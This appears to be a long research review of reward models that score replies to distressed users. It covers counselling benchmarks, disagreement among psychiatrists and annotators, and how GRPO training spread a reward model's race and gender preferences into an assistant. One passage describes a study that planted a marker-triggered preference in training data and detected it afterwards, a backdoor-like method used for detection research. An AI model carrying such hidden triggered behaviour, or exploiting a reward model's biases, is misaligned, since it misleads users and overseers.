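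Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs’ Psycho-Counseling Skills*, report accuracies that are further apart. Four language models each replied as a therapist to messages from people seeking counselling, for instance about constant worry and fear. GPT-4o rated the replies on seven principles, including empathy, safety and respect for the client's autonomy. Each of the 2,324 test pairs consists of the highest- and lowest-rated replies to a message. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model preferred the higher-rated reply in 87.3% of pairs. Two older Skywork models, built on Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, did so in 69.2% and 57.9% of pairs respectively.

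Nemotron and the Llama-based Skywork model must therefore disagree on at least 29.4% of these pairs, and may disagree on up to 54.8%. The minimum holds even if GPT-4o's ratings are poor, because two models that agree with the same labels at different rates must disagree with each other at least as often as the difference between those rates. Both replies in a pair answer the same message, so a uniform shift in scores can't explain the disagreement. A developer who switched from one reward model to the other would reverse which reply scores higher for at least 29% of these messages.

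The Llama-based Skywork model was also overconfident. Zhang and colleagues converted score margins into predicted preferences and computed the Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the label. Lower scores are better, and a model that always predicted 50% would get 0.25. Nemotron got 0.10. The Llama-based Skywork model got 0.38, which means that many of its wrong choices must have had wide margins, and RLHF amplifies wide margins.

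GPT-4o's ratings match expert judgement fairly well. Two psychotherapists judged 200 of the dataset's pairs. One agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 184 pairs and the other on 170, and they agreed with each other on 174 (87%). Reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on other pairs from the dataset reached about 98% accuracy on the test pairs, so they had probably learned to match GPT-4o's ratings more closely than the two therapists matched each other's.

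### Weaknesses of the counselling benchmark

In Zhou and colleagues' pairs, language models wrote all the rival replies, whereas the references come from counsellors or from the synthetic cases. A reward model that favours the polished style of language models would make errors on the real cases even if it detected every harm. A better control would be a reply from the same language model to the same prompt, without the harmful instruction. If reward models also scored those harmless replies above the counsellor's, many of their apparent errors would be due to style.

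Zhou and colleagues discarded replies that were much longer or shorter than those in real cases, which should at least have limited the effect of length. They also dropped rival replies that were obviously poor. But in practice, bad advice usually comes from assistants that haven't been instructed to do harm. Such an assistant is more likely to fail an anxious person by being long-winded or agreeing too readily, and the benchmark may contain few replies like that.

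To test whether the benchmark predicts anything useful, the researchers had four language models write 16 replies to each prompt in a separate set. Each reward model picked the reply it scored highest, and the researchers compared that reply with the counsellor's using BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar the words in two texts are. The reward models' ranking on this measure correlated at .70 with their ranking on the benchmark and at .63 with their ranking on Malik and colleagues' general benchmark. The p-values imply that the comparison included only nine reward models, so the difference between .70 and .63 means very little. The test is also somewhat circular, because a reward model that prefers the counsellor's wording on the benchmark will tend to pick similarly worded replies here, whether or not they help anyone. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore doesn't fully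 capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate.

Because everyone in the benchmark is in therapy, it has no comparison group. It shows how well reward models rank replies to people in therapy, but not whether the models would rank the same replies differently for someone who is calm.

### Five replies to the same question

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) varied the user's motive while keeping the replies the same. The study is about refusals, and none of its users is in distress. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each of 45 questions that someone could ask for good or bad reasons, such as how to recover deleted messages from a phone. For 20 of these questions, 480 American participants imagined having a given motive and rated a reply on seven-point scales. The motive might be to rescue a relative's family messages or to expose someone else's private ones. The table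 shows how ratings of each kind of refusal differed from ratings of a full answer.

| Reply | What it does | Satisfaction | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | Stays general and vague, without admitting that it leaves anything out | −1.41 | +1.11 |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | −2.68 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | Declines and offers related information | −2.74 | +2.27 |
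| Direct refusal | Declines without explanation | −3.45 | +2.85 |

Five reward models and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, then scored all five replies to each question three times, once with no motive in the prompt, once with the innocent motive and once with the malicious one. Because each model has its own scale, Zheng and colleagues standardised the scores within each model. This makes the sizes of changes in score easier to compare across models and leaves each model's ranking of the replies unchanged.

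On the 45 questions, most reward models ranked full or partial compliance higher when the user's motive was innocent, and direct or explained refusals higher when it was malicious. Most people would consider this change appropriate.

The models disagreed on a second set of 440 questions, which sound harmful but can have innocent explanations. QRM-Gemma-2-27B and a Tulu model ranked the full answer first whatever the motive, and the others ranked it lower. One of the others was a Skywork model that, like QRM-Gemma, is a version of Gemma 2 27B, so models with the same base can rank answers differently.

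Zheng and colleagues conclude that reward models undervalue partial compliance. Users disliked it least of the four refusals, but reward models often ranked it lowest of the four. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that partial compliance was among the favoured replies when the motive was innocent. Participants' satisfaction isn't a good standard here, because they were happiest with full answers even when playing someone with bad intentions. Partial compliance also hides that it is a refusal. A distressed person who gets a vague reply to an urgent question may not realise that they should ask someone else, so a reward model that prefers an open refusal could be right.

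The design is more useful for our purposes than the results. Every reply gets a score under every description of the user, whereas the profile experiment scored only one reply per question. Suppose researchers wrote a panicked and a calm version of the same message, along with five replies: reassurance before steps, steps before reassurance, steps alone, a question about what is wrong, and a suggestion to talk to someone. For any two replies y₁ and y₂, they could calculate

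[r(panicked, y₁) − r(panicked, y₂)] − [r(calm, y₁) − r(calm, y₂)].

Score shifts cancel out here, so the result is the change in ranking. Five replies give ten such comparisons for each message. The sign of the first bracket shows which of the two replies a reward model prefers for the panicked user. Comparing these signs across reward models would measure their disagreement without requiring a common scale or a decision about which reply is right.

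Researchers would want to test several wordings of each reply so that one awkward phrase couldn't decide the outcome. They could also ask people who have been in similar distress to rate the replies. Zheng and colleagues' participants each rated one reply per question, while the reward models scored all five, so a new study should have people compare the replies too. None of the studies discussed so far has run this test on distressed users.

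### Whether knowing the user helps

In such a test, the user's state would be plain from the message. In practice it often isn't, and an assistant could only infer it from earlier conversations. Ma and colleagues examined whether reward models can use that kind of information, using pairs in which one reply meets a user's own criteria and the other avoids them. Their users' histories are past questions on topics such as lifestyle and society, so any conclusion about emotional state is an inference.

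One of their users asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The user's history includes earlier requests for the supervisor's guidance, and one of the criteria is communication with the supervisor. The preferred reply recommends talking openly with her and suggests proposing a change of direction. The other reply attributes the boredom to a stale topic and recommends moving the research towards newer interests. Both replies are sensible, but only the first answers the question, and a reward model could detect that without knowing anything about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute reward models' better-than-chance results without a user profile to this overlap between users' preferences and general taste.

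Writing style could be another reason. A simple classifier that counted only function words, such as "the" and "but", identified the preferred reply with 61% to 65% accuracy, close to that of several reward models. However, unlike the reward models, the classifier had trained on pairs from the benchmark. When Ma and colleagues had a language model paraphrase all the replies, the reward models' accuracy changed by at most about two percentage points, so they probably weren't relying much on exact wording.

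Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, chose correctly in 72% to 76% of pairs without the user's profile, and in 98% to 99% when it received the profile and the user's criteria. But the model had also written the replies, by following or avoiding those same criteria. The result therefore shows that the pairs differ in the intended way, but not that a reward model could work out the criteria for itself.

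Ma and colleagues therefore trained a separate language model to predict the criteria from the user's history and current question. With these predictions, reward models were generally at least as accurate as they had been without any information about the user, and often more accurate.

Training reward models to use information about the user had mixed results. Ma and colleagues compared five training methods on three topics. Adding a user profile raised accuracy in 12 of the 15 comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B as the base, by up to 7.4 percentage points, but in only five with Llama 3.2 3B. Many of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. For two of the methods, the version "without" a profile lacked only a summary of the user and still received other context about them. The choice of base model again mattered more than the information about the user, as an ordinary Bradley–Terry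 model built on the 3B base without the summary beat every 8B model that had one.

It is also unclear how well these accuracies predict the quality of an assistant trained with the reward model. Ma and colleagues trained a small language model with each of six reward models and had an LLM judge rate the resulting assistants by the users' criteria. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy, about 54% on average, produced the second-best assistant. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and assistant quality was .37, which could easily be chance with six models. Ma and colleagues still call their benchmark a faithful predictor, mainly because two older benchmarks did worse.

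Accuracy dropped when Ma and colleagues put users' past posts into the prompt unprocessed. Shifting both replies' scores by the same amount can't cause such a drop, so the extra text must have changed which reply scored higher, and more often for the worse than for the better. This makes it less safe to assume that Harry and colleagues' profile cards only moved all scores up or down together. A card is shorter than ten old posts and describes the user's anxiety outright, so it might disrupt the ranking less, or it might change the ranking in a way that suits the user.

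## How far clinicians and annotators agree on a good reply

Every accuracy figure in the counselling studies depends on someone's judgement of which reply is better, as does the training of a reward model. If experts disagree about how to answer distressed users, reward models trained on different experts' judgements will score replies differently, even if each model learns those judgements well.

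### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement among three psychiatrists trained in the United States. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users covering ten kinds of risk, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm, delusions and anxious avoidance. The messages varied in severity and in how openly the user described the problem. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of them, giving 360 replies. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then each rated every reply independently, without knowing which model had written it.

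They rated replies on eight five-point scales, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Two scales cover safety (the severity and likelihood of any harm) and six cover quality. The main measure of agreement is again the intraclass correlation (ICC), here the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between replies. The rest comes from error and differences in how strict the raters were. The table also gives each psychiatrist's average rating and Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

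| Scale | ICC | α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | .087 | −.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | .161 | −.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | .186 | −.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | .204 | .067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | .204 | −.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | .256 | .062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
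| Actionability and encouragement | .274 | .131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | .295 | .209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Jafari and colleagues follow the convention that an ICC below .40 is poor, and all eight ICCs are well below that. The ICC for all ratings together is .269. For the average of the three psychiatrists' ratings, it is .525, which counts as fair.

The disagreement looks milder when measured in points on the scale. The psychiatrists' ratings differed from their shared mean by about half a point on average. Ratings of 5, 4 and 4 would differ from their mean by 0.44 on average, and ratings of 5, 4 and 3 by 0.67. Most of the replies were decent, so the ratings bunch towards the top of most scales. With so little variation between replies, even modest disagreement produces a low ICC.

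According to the abstract, disagreement was highest for suicide and self-harm. In the paper's figures, however, it was slightly higher for replies about hallucinations (0.602 points) than for those about suicidal thoughts (0.598) or self-harm (0.566), and lowest for ADHD (0.461). These differences are small. The ten most disputed replies support the abstract's claim better, since seven of them concerned suicide or self-harm, which together make up only a fifth of the data.

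### Different standards and different rankings

Four of the α values are negative. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others systematically scored it low. But α also turns negative when raters only use different parts of the scale. If psychiatrist A gave every reply a 4 and psychiatrist C gave every reply a 2, α would be about −1, even though they never ranked any two replies differently. The ICCs are all positive, so on average the psychiatrists' ratings rose and fell together, though weakly.

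C came close to doing this on boundaries, giving a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that A had given a 4. Judging by the published averages and distributions, differences between the psychiatrists' average scores account for roughly 70% of the variation on this scale. Subtracting each psychiatrist's average before calculating the ICC would raise it from .087 to about .3, which is still poor. On active listening, the three averages are close, so the disagreement is almost entirely about particular replies.

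The distinction matters because most reward models learn from comparisons. A strict rater and a generous one can choose the same reply from every pair, and then the difference in their scores has no effect on the comparisons, just as adding the same amount to every score would have none. A rater who gives nearly every reply a 2 shows almost no preference on that scale. The study therefore shows that psychiatrists hold different standards, but it is weaker evidence that they would choose different replies. All four models appear to have answered the same 90 messages, which would give each message four replies and six possible pairs. Jafari and colleagues don't report how often the psychiatrists ordered those pairs the same way, but the published data could probably show it.

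### Three clinical outlooks

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A, who treats children, first asked whether a reply could hurt someone and generally accepted it if it couldn't. B, who treats adults, cared most about whether the person would seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply might make someone close the chat and not come back. C stressed culture and circumstances, since a reply that suits one community might be wrong for another.

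A's and C's outlooks explain their dispute over boundaries well. C gave high marks only to replies that reminded the user they were talking to an AI, not a professional, because an assistant can't know how isolated a user is or whom else they might consult. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both positions are reasonable, and reading the replies more carefully would not reconcile them.

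They explain the harm ratings less well. C gave the highest numbers on the two harm scales, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as seeing the most harm, but 5 is the safest rating on the study's rubric. C therefore rated the replies as safer than the other two raters did, but less adequate in boundaries and empathy. The "safety-first" psychiatrist found slightly more harm in them than C did.

Only one psychiatrist represents each outlook, and each described theirs after finishing the ratings. A's generous ratings might come from putting safety first, or A might just rate generously. The psychiatrists rated each reply only once, so the study can't show how much they would still disagree if they rated everything again. Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*, a university news article, adds that the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference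 talk and that the audience split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness, but it gives no figures for the split.

### What averaging does to opposed ratings

In this invented example, two psychiatrists rate three replies to a frightened user. One values warmth, as A does, and the other requires each reply to say clearly that the user is talking to an AI.

| Reply | Psychiatrist 1 | Psychiatrist 2 | Average |
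|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, suggests a therapist, never mentions being an AI | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Opens by saying it is an AI and no substitute for a professional | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Lukewarm, with a vague disclaimer at the end | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The lukewarm reply has the highest average score, although both psychiatrists consider it mediocre. A reward model that learned to predict these averages would steer the assistant towards a kind of reply that neither would have written. Averaging can also favour a good compromise, as it would have if both had given the third reply a 4, and many clinical teams work by compromise.

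Pooling comparisons gives a different result from averaging ratings. Psychiatrist 1 ranks the replies warm, lukewarm, disclaimer, and psychiatrist 2 ranks them in reverse. Each pair of replies then gets one vote each way, so the best-fitting scores are equal and training leaves the assistant unchanged. If instead 55% of the comparisons between the warm reply and the disclaimer come from people like psychiatrist 1, the warm reply scores log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points, higher. At β = 0.1, that difference can make the warm reply more than seven times as likely as the disclaimer. How the assistant treats frightened people could therefore depend on which annotators were available that month.

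If one company hired only clinicians like psychiatrist 1 and another only clinicians like psychiatrist 2, their reward models would learn to rank the warm reply and the disclaimer in opposite orders, even though neither company had made a mistake. On a benchmark labeled by psychiatrist 1, the second company's model would still score zero on this pair.

### Clinicians who check replies against a list

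Clinicians agree more when they answer narrower questions. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested how 25 language models respond to suicide and self-harm crises in 718 simulated conversations. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. For each conversation, a language model drafted a list of criteria, such as whether the reply gives the number of a crisis line, and a clinician revised and extended it. To check the automated scoring, three licensed clinicians judged whether replies in 75 of the conversations met each criterion, making 2,908 judgements in all. Pairs of clinicians agreed 83.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 75.0% of the criteria.

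The table divides these results by subject. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The last column, calculated from agreement and kappa, gives the probability that a second clinician agrees when the first reaches the less common verdict. That verdict is "met" for disclaimers and de-escalation and "not met" for the other subjects.

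| Does the reply ... | Agreement | Kappa | Criteria met | Colleague concurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include disclaimers | 92.8% | .274 | 5% | 31% |
| Give useful resources | 89.5% | .771 | 64% | 85% |
| Avoid moralising | 85.9% | .206 | 90% | 28% |
| Avoid harmful content | 84.4% | .387 | 85% | 48% |
| De-escalate | 80.9% | .614 | 45% | 79% |
| Show compassion | 79.7% | .457 | 75% | 59% |
| Identify the crisis | 75.1% | .332 | 75% | 50% |

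Clinicians agreed least on whether the reply had identified the crisis. When one clinician judged that it had not, another agreed only half the time.

Disclaimers have the highest agreement, although boundaries and disclaimers came last in the psychiatrists' ratings. The last column mostly explains this apparent contradiction. About 95% of the judgements were that a reply didn't meet the disclaimer criterion, and clinicians easily agree that something is absent. When one clinician thought a disclaimer was good enough, a colleague agreed 31% of the time. Rein and colleagues argue that kappa is misleading when nearly all verdicts are the same, and they prefer a coefficient that puts agreement on disclaimers at .92. That coefficient fairly summarises how often the clinicians agree overall, but it gives little information about the replies that might have passed.

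Rein and colleagues attribute clinicians' disagreement over whether a reply identified the crisis to unclear instructions, not to the subjectivity of clinical judgement. The instructions didn't specify whether a criterion such as "identifies that this could be a suicide attempt" required the reply to say so, or whether it was enough to act on it, for instance by asking whether the person is safe. Rein and colleagues reached this conclusion after finding no support for two other explanations, indirect signs of distress and vague criteria. Agreement was slightly higher when users only hinted at distress (79.3%) than when they stated it openly (74.0%), and it was no higher for criteria that quoted the user's own words.

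Clearer instructions would very likely raise agreement, but whoever writes them has to decide whether an assistant should tell a person in crisis that it thinks they may be suicidal, which is a question about care. The clinicians would then agree because someone had decided for them. Their 83.4% agreement also covers only whether replies met the listed criteria, not whether the clinicians would have chosen the same criteria or weighted them the same way.

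The same three clinicians also rated 492 individual assistant messages as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, and said whether each was fit to send. Kappa was about .03 for safety and .05 for fitness to send, so low that Rein and colleagues withdrew the ratings. Kappa could be close to zero despite high agreement if the clinicians rated nearly every message safe, and the paper doesn't give the raw percentages. Still, kappa was .64 for all criteria together, which suggests that clinicians agree much better on what a reply contains than on whether it is acceptable.

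### People who disagree with themselves

Ordinary annotators make most of the judgements in preference datasets. The evidence on their consistency isn't specific to distressed users.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to choose between two replies to their own past questions, one of which drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of the choices without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 51 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first rated one reply much better and 58.6% when they had rated it slightly better. In some of the other cases, they may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other reply.

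In a simple model of the 68% figure, each person has a settled preference, any one choice matches it with probability p, and errors on different days are independent. Two choices by the same person then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p = 0.8. Under these assumptions, even a reward model that predicted everyone's settled preferences perfectly would match only 80% of their recorded choices. Two people with the same preferences would agree with each other 68% of the time, so 68% agreement between annotators needn't mean that their values differ.

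Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that ratings always reflect a settled preference. In PRISM, they compared ratings that the same person had given to near-identical chatbot exchanges. The ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 comparisons. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They also compared requests with the same meaning but different wording in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests are. The ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases, though this result is based on only three pairs of requests.

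Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish people who have no view and answer only because someone asked from people who form a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind. They mention emotional support as a subject where people are likely to do the latter. An annotator who reads a panicked message might think of a friend who needed comfort, and a week later of one who needed a plan. The researchers also point out that one annotator might take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Repeated tests would not reveal this difference if each annotator applied their own meaning consistently.

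Such inconsistencies don't always cancel out, either. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. The scale itself might explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower harm ratings, since people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

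### Error to reduce, or a choice to state

If disagreement is mostly error, developers should collect more judgements and write better instructions. If each independent judgement matches the settled preference with probability p = 0.8, the majority of three matches it 90% of the time, and the majority of nine 98% of the time. Rein and colleagues' results suggest that clinicians make this kind of error too. Their automated scorer, a panel of three language models, agreed with the individual clinicians better (kappa .73) than the clinicians agreed with each other (.64). We would expect this if the clinicians shared a standard and each applied it a little unevenly.

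If half of all psychiatrists share C's view of disclaimers and half share A's, collecting more judgements only measures the split more precisely. Jafari and colleagues think their results reflect this kind of disagreement, and that longer calibration would produce conformity instead of insight. They recommend that experts declare their clinical outlook before rating, that developers disclose whose outlook shaped a system, and that strong disagreement trigger human review. A crisis line could choose raters whose outlook suits its callers. Choosing raters for a general assistant is harder because the next user could be in danger or just curious about breathing exercises.

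The disagreement probably includes both error and real differences over care, but nobody has measured how much of each. One way to separate them would be to give clinicians the same pairs of replies twice, some weeks apart. If clinicians agreed with themselves no more often than with their colleagues, error would explain most of the disagreement. If they agreed with themselves 95% of the time and with their colleagues 70% of the time, most of it would reflect real differences over care. Real differences seem likely to explain most of the disagreement about disclaimers, since C could state the rule behind the ratings and followed it in nearly every case. For disagreement about whether a reply feels compassionate, error is at least as plausible an explanation.

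### Plain harm and acceptable replies

Clinicians agree much more when one of the replies is plainly bad. In 96% of pairs in the benchmark of CBT replies, at least two of the three practitioners preferred the counsellor's reply to one written to do harm. Agreement was lower in DistressBench, where the harm was often mild or doubtful. When one clinician found something harmful in a reply, another agreed only 48% of the time. The replies came from current assistants, which rarely say anything clearly dangerous, so most of the suspected harms were presumably borderline.

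Reward models could well show the same pattern, consistently giving low scores to replies that belittle a suicidal user but differing on whether opening with comfort scores higher than opening with a crisis line. This is an inference from their labels. It matters for training because an assistant that has already learned to avoid plain harm will mostly produce acceptable replies for the reward model to compare, and experts agree least about those. A test set full of obviously harmful replies could therefore make two reward models look nearly the same even if they would train assistants that treat distressed people quite differently.

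## What training does with a reward model that reacts to who is asking

A difference between reward models matters to users only if it carries over to the assistants trained on them. Testing this requires training an assistant and examining its replies. Demir and colleagues published a detailed experiment of this kind in October 2026, but it concerns race and gender, so anything it suggests about distressed users is an inference.

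In an earlier attempt, in 2023, Shen and colleagues trained two chatbots from the same LLaMA model on questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The first learned from a standard reward model, and the second from a reward model with extra training on similar-looking questions that need different answers, like the RAM and ROM pair. On 500 new questions, human raters preferred the second chatbot's answer 42.2% of the time and the first's 31.1% of the time, and were unsure about the rest. They also found the second chatbot more useful (57.8% against 50.9%, where 50% means partly useful), but no more relevant and hardly more factual.

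The extra training made the reward model better at telling which answer suits a question and which question suits an answer. Reinforcement learning mainly uses the first skill, so the result doesn't show that comparable scores across prompts make a better chatbot. With only one chatbot per reward model, some of the gap between the chatbots could also be luck. But the reward model's accuracy on ordinary preference pairs hardly changed, so the usual test would have missed whatever made the second chatbot better.

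### Prompts that differ in one detail

Demir and colleagues took user requests from four public datasets, covering health questions, everyday advice and facts about public figures. A language model turned each request into two versions that differ only in whether they mention a black or white person, or a woman or man. In one pair, "a white person" and "a black person" each ask how to reach a long-term savings goal.

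Of the 2,582 pairs, 1,636 are for race and 946 for gender. A second language model labelled 1,737 of them invariant (both versions should get the same advice in the same tone), 379 dependent (a correct answer differs) and 466 agnostic (either approach is fine). These proportions partly reflect the labelling rules, under which positively framed requests counted as invariant by default and the model had to name the content that should differ to label a pair dependent.

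The assistant started as Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model from Alibaba. The researchers fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never mention a person, to minimise any bias before reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model treated the two versions of a prompt nearly alike, though it wasn't very helpful. This starting point makes any later growth in bias easy to see, but it is unusual, since developers normally fine-tune assistants on conversations that often mention people.

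### The same reply under both prompts

The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the better models on the benchmark of counselling replies. Before training the assistant with it, the researchers sampled 16 replies to each prompt in the invariant pairs and scored each reply under both versions of its prompt. The table shows the score under the white or male version minus the score under the black or female version.

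| | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| Average size of the difference, ignoring its sign | 0.508 | 0.437 |
| White or male version scored higher | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Average for replies written for the white or male version | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Average for replies written for the black or female version | +0.153 | +0.088 |

The last two rows separate a score shift from a ranking change. Write w and b for the white and black versions of a prompt, and y_w and y_b for replies written for each. On average,

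r(w, y_w) − r(b, y_w) = 0.331 and r(w, y_b) − r(b, y_b) = 0.153.

The mean of these two numbers, about 0.24, is the shift in favour of the white version. Half the difference between them is about 0.09. Rearranging the terms shows what this second quantity means:

½ [(r(w, y_w) − r(w, y_b)) + (r(b, y_b) − r(b, y_w))] ≈ 0.09.

Each inner bracket compares two replies under the same prompt, so the reward model scored replies written for the prompt's own group slightly higher than those written for the other group. The same calculation gives about 0.15 for gender.

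These averages may hide larger ranking changes. The difference for race averaged about twice as much when its sign was ignored, so it must vary from reply to reply with a standard deviation of at least 0.45 points (0.37 for gender). This variation changes how replies to the same prompt compare with each other only if it occurs among those replies, not if scores just shift more for some prompts than for others. The paper doesn't report how much of the variation was within prompts and how much was between them.

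### What GRPO removes and what it keeps

GRPO draws a group of replies to one prompt, 16 in this experiment, and scores them. It then subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

z_i = (r_i − average of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes replies with a positive z more likely and replies with a negative z less likely. Suppose a group contains four replies to the anxious student, two that open with reassurance and two that open with steps.

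| Invented case | Reassurance scores | Steps scores | z for reassurance | z for steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | +1 | −1 |
| All scores two points lower | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Margin cut to 0.1 | 2.1, 2.1 | 2, 2 | +1 | −1 |
| Ranking reversed | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | −1 | +1 |

Training compares each response's score with the group average, so lowering every score by two points doesn't change the training signal, but reversing the ranking reverses it.

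The third case is less reassuring because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which shrinks with the margin, so a margin of 0.1 has the same effect as a margin of 1. But real replies also differ in accuracy, length and other ways, which increases the standard deviation and reduces the effect of a small preference. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, for example, the own-group preference of 0.15 for gender would be a tenth of a standard deviation. A small preference can still add up over many training steps if its direction stays the same.

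The penalty for moving away from the starting model was also weak, so it probably did little to limit how far the assistant changed. Demir and colleagues set its strength, β, to 0.001, a hundredth of the default that Rafailov and colleagues used. The two values aren't directly comparable, because GRPO standardises its rewards.

### A thousand training steps

The researchers first trained the assistant for 1,000 steps with ordinary GRPO, using only invariant pairs. Its replies to separate prompts that mention no race or gender earned increasing rewards, so it was becoming more helpful as measured by the reward model.

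The model trained with ordinary GRPO also began to treat the groups differently. One test, DiscrimEval, has 70 scenarios in which a model must answer yes or no to a consequential question about someone, such as whether to approve a loan. The researchers kept everyone's age at 30, varied race and gender, and compared the log odds of a yes. The ordinary GRPO model had a larger gap between groups than models trained with any of the four remedies they tried. It also had the lowest accuracy on multiple-choice questions where the right answer treats both groups equally.

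To evaluate open-ended replies, three language models scored them on four criteria:

- The advice would stay the same if the person's race or gender changed.
- The reply assumes the same ability and sophistication.
- Its warmth, formality and directness don't depend on the group.
- It makes no comments about race or gender that nobody asked for.

Scores on all four fell during ordinary GRPO. When a user asked how to help "white grandma" find a Medicare plan, the trained assistant gave general advice. For "black grandma", it began with the need for culturally competent support and recommended searching for a "Black Medicare navigator". The experts' labelling policy treats such requests as invariant, though some people would find the second reply thoughtful, since health care does differ between groups. A reply about chefs' training is harder to defend. It said that women in food are twice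 as likely to find mentorship, but only when the question was about women.

The judges were not very consistent, with an average kappa of 0.26 on the invariant pairs, partly because most replies scored near the top of the scale. Averaging over many replies reduces this noise, but not a bias the three judges share. Each judge also received only one reply at a time and had to infer what the other group would have gotten. An assistant that lectured both groups about race in the same way would therefore still lose points.

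Another common bias test, the multiple-choice BBQ, did not detect the problem. The model trained with ordinary GRPO scored better on it than the starting model. A test of how assistants treat distressed users could fail in the same way if it only had the assistants choose between fixed answers.

### Whether the reward model was responsible

Under each group's prompt, the researchers scored replies written for that group and replies written for the other, swapping words such as "she" and "he" where necessary. At the start of training, the two sets scored almost the same. After ordinary GRPO, replies written for the prompt's own group scored clearly higher. The assistant had learned to write things that the reward model scored highly only when the prompt mentioned that group.

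This is what we would expect if the own-group preference had passed from the reward model into the assistant. But the experiment has no run with a reward model that ignores race and gender, so some of the effect could come from reinforcement learning in general. For instance, if training makes replies more elaborate, they have more room for remarks about groups. *BiasReducer* (2026) trains the same assistants with an original reward model and an edited version, keeping the prompts, penalty and training schedule the same, and that design would help here. Still, three of Demir and colleagues' remedies alter only the rewards, and all three reduced the effect, which is decent evidence that the rewards were at least partly responsible.

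Reinforcement learning doesn't always strengthen a reward model's preferences. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, planted an artificial preference in the training data of small assistants that answered questions about documents. If a document contained a rare marker, the feedback favoured replies with a particular pattern, such as a string of emoji. The researchers then measured how much the marker raised the probability of this pattern in the trained assistants' replies. They conclude that reinforcement learning weakened the preference without removing it. On one dataset, a detector built on this measure identified 67% of the assistants trained on the marked documents while wrongly flagging 10% of the others.

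The contrast is probably partly due to how often the preference applied. The marker affected about 1% of the training examples, while every prompt in the main experiment on race and gender mentioned one or the other. GRPO can also reinforce only replies that the assistant already sometimes produces, and a comment about women's careers is more likely to come up than a fixed string of emoji. If this is right, a preference about how to answer distressed users would have a stronger effect when many training prompts express distress and both kinds of reply are already common.

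Nobody knows how large such effects are in commercial assistants. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces how bias from annotators' own state could pass through the reward model into an assistant's replies, and notes that no one has yet measured the size of this effect in actual RLHF systems.

### Comparing both groups' replies under one prompt

Demir and colleagues tried four remedies. The most direct penalises the assistant when its next-word probabilities differ between the two versions of a prompt. This worked well on multiple-choice tests. But in longer replies, the assistant inserted short remarks about race or gender into otherwise similar text, and the two replies became less alike as they went on.

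The second remedy scores each reply under both versions and uses the average. This lowers the score of a reply that does well under only one version, but not always enough. For example, scores of 10 and 2 average 6, which beats two scores of 5. An assistant trained this way gave a man a plain comparison of fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages, but told a woman that women often prefer fixed rates and that these were the safer choice for them.

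The third remedy pushes the average rewards for the two groups' replies to be equal, which would make sense if scores under different prompts shared a scale. The fourth and most successful remedy avoids that assumption by comparing both groups' replies under the same prompt. Suppose the reward model adds one point to every reply when the prompt mentions a man. Under the same prompt, either both replies get the extra point or neither does, so the difference between their scores stays the same.

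| Situation | Replies written for | Average under the woman's prompt | Average under the man's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same advice for both | Woman | 4 | 5 |
| Same advice for both | Man | 4 | 5 |
| Remarks about each group | Woman | 5 | 5 |
| Remarks about each group | Man | 4 | 6 |

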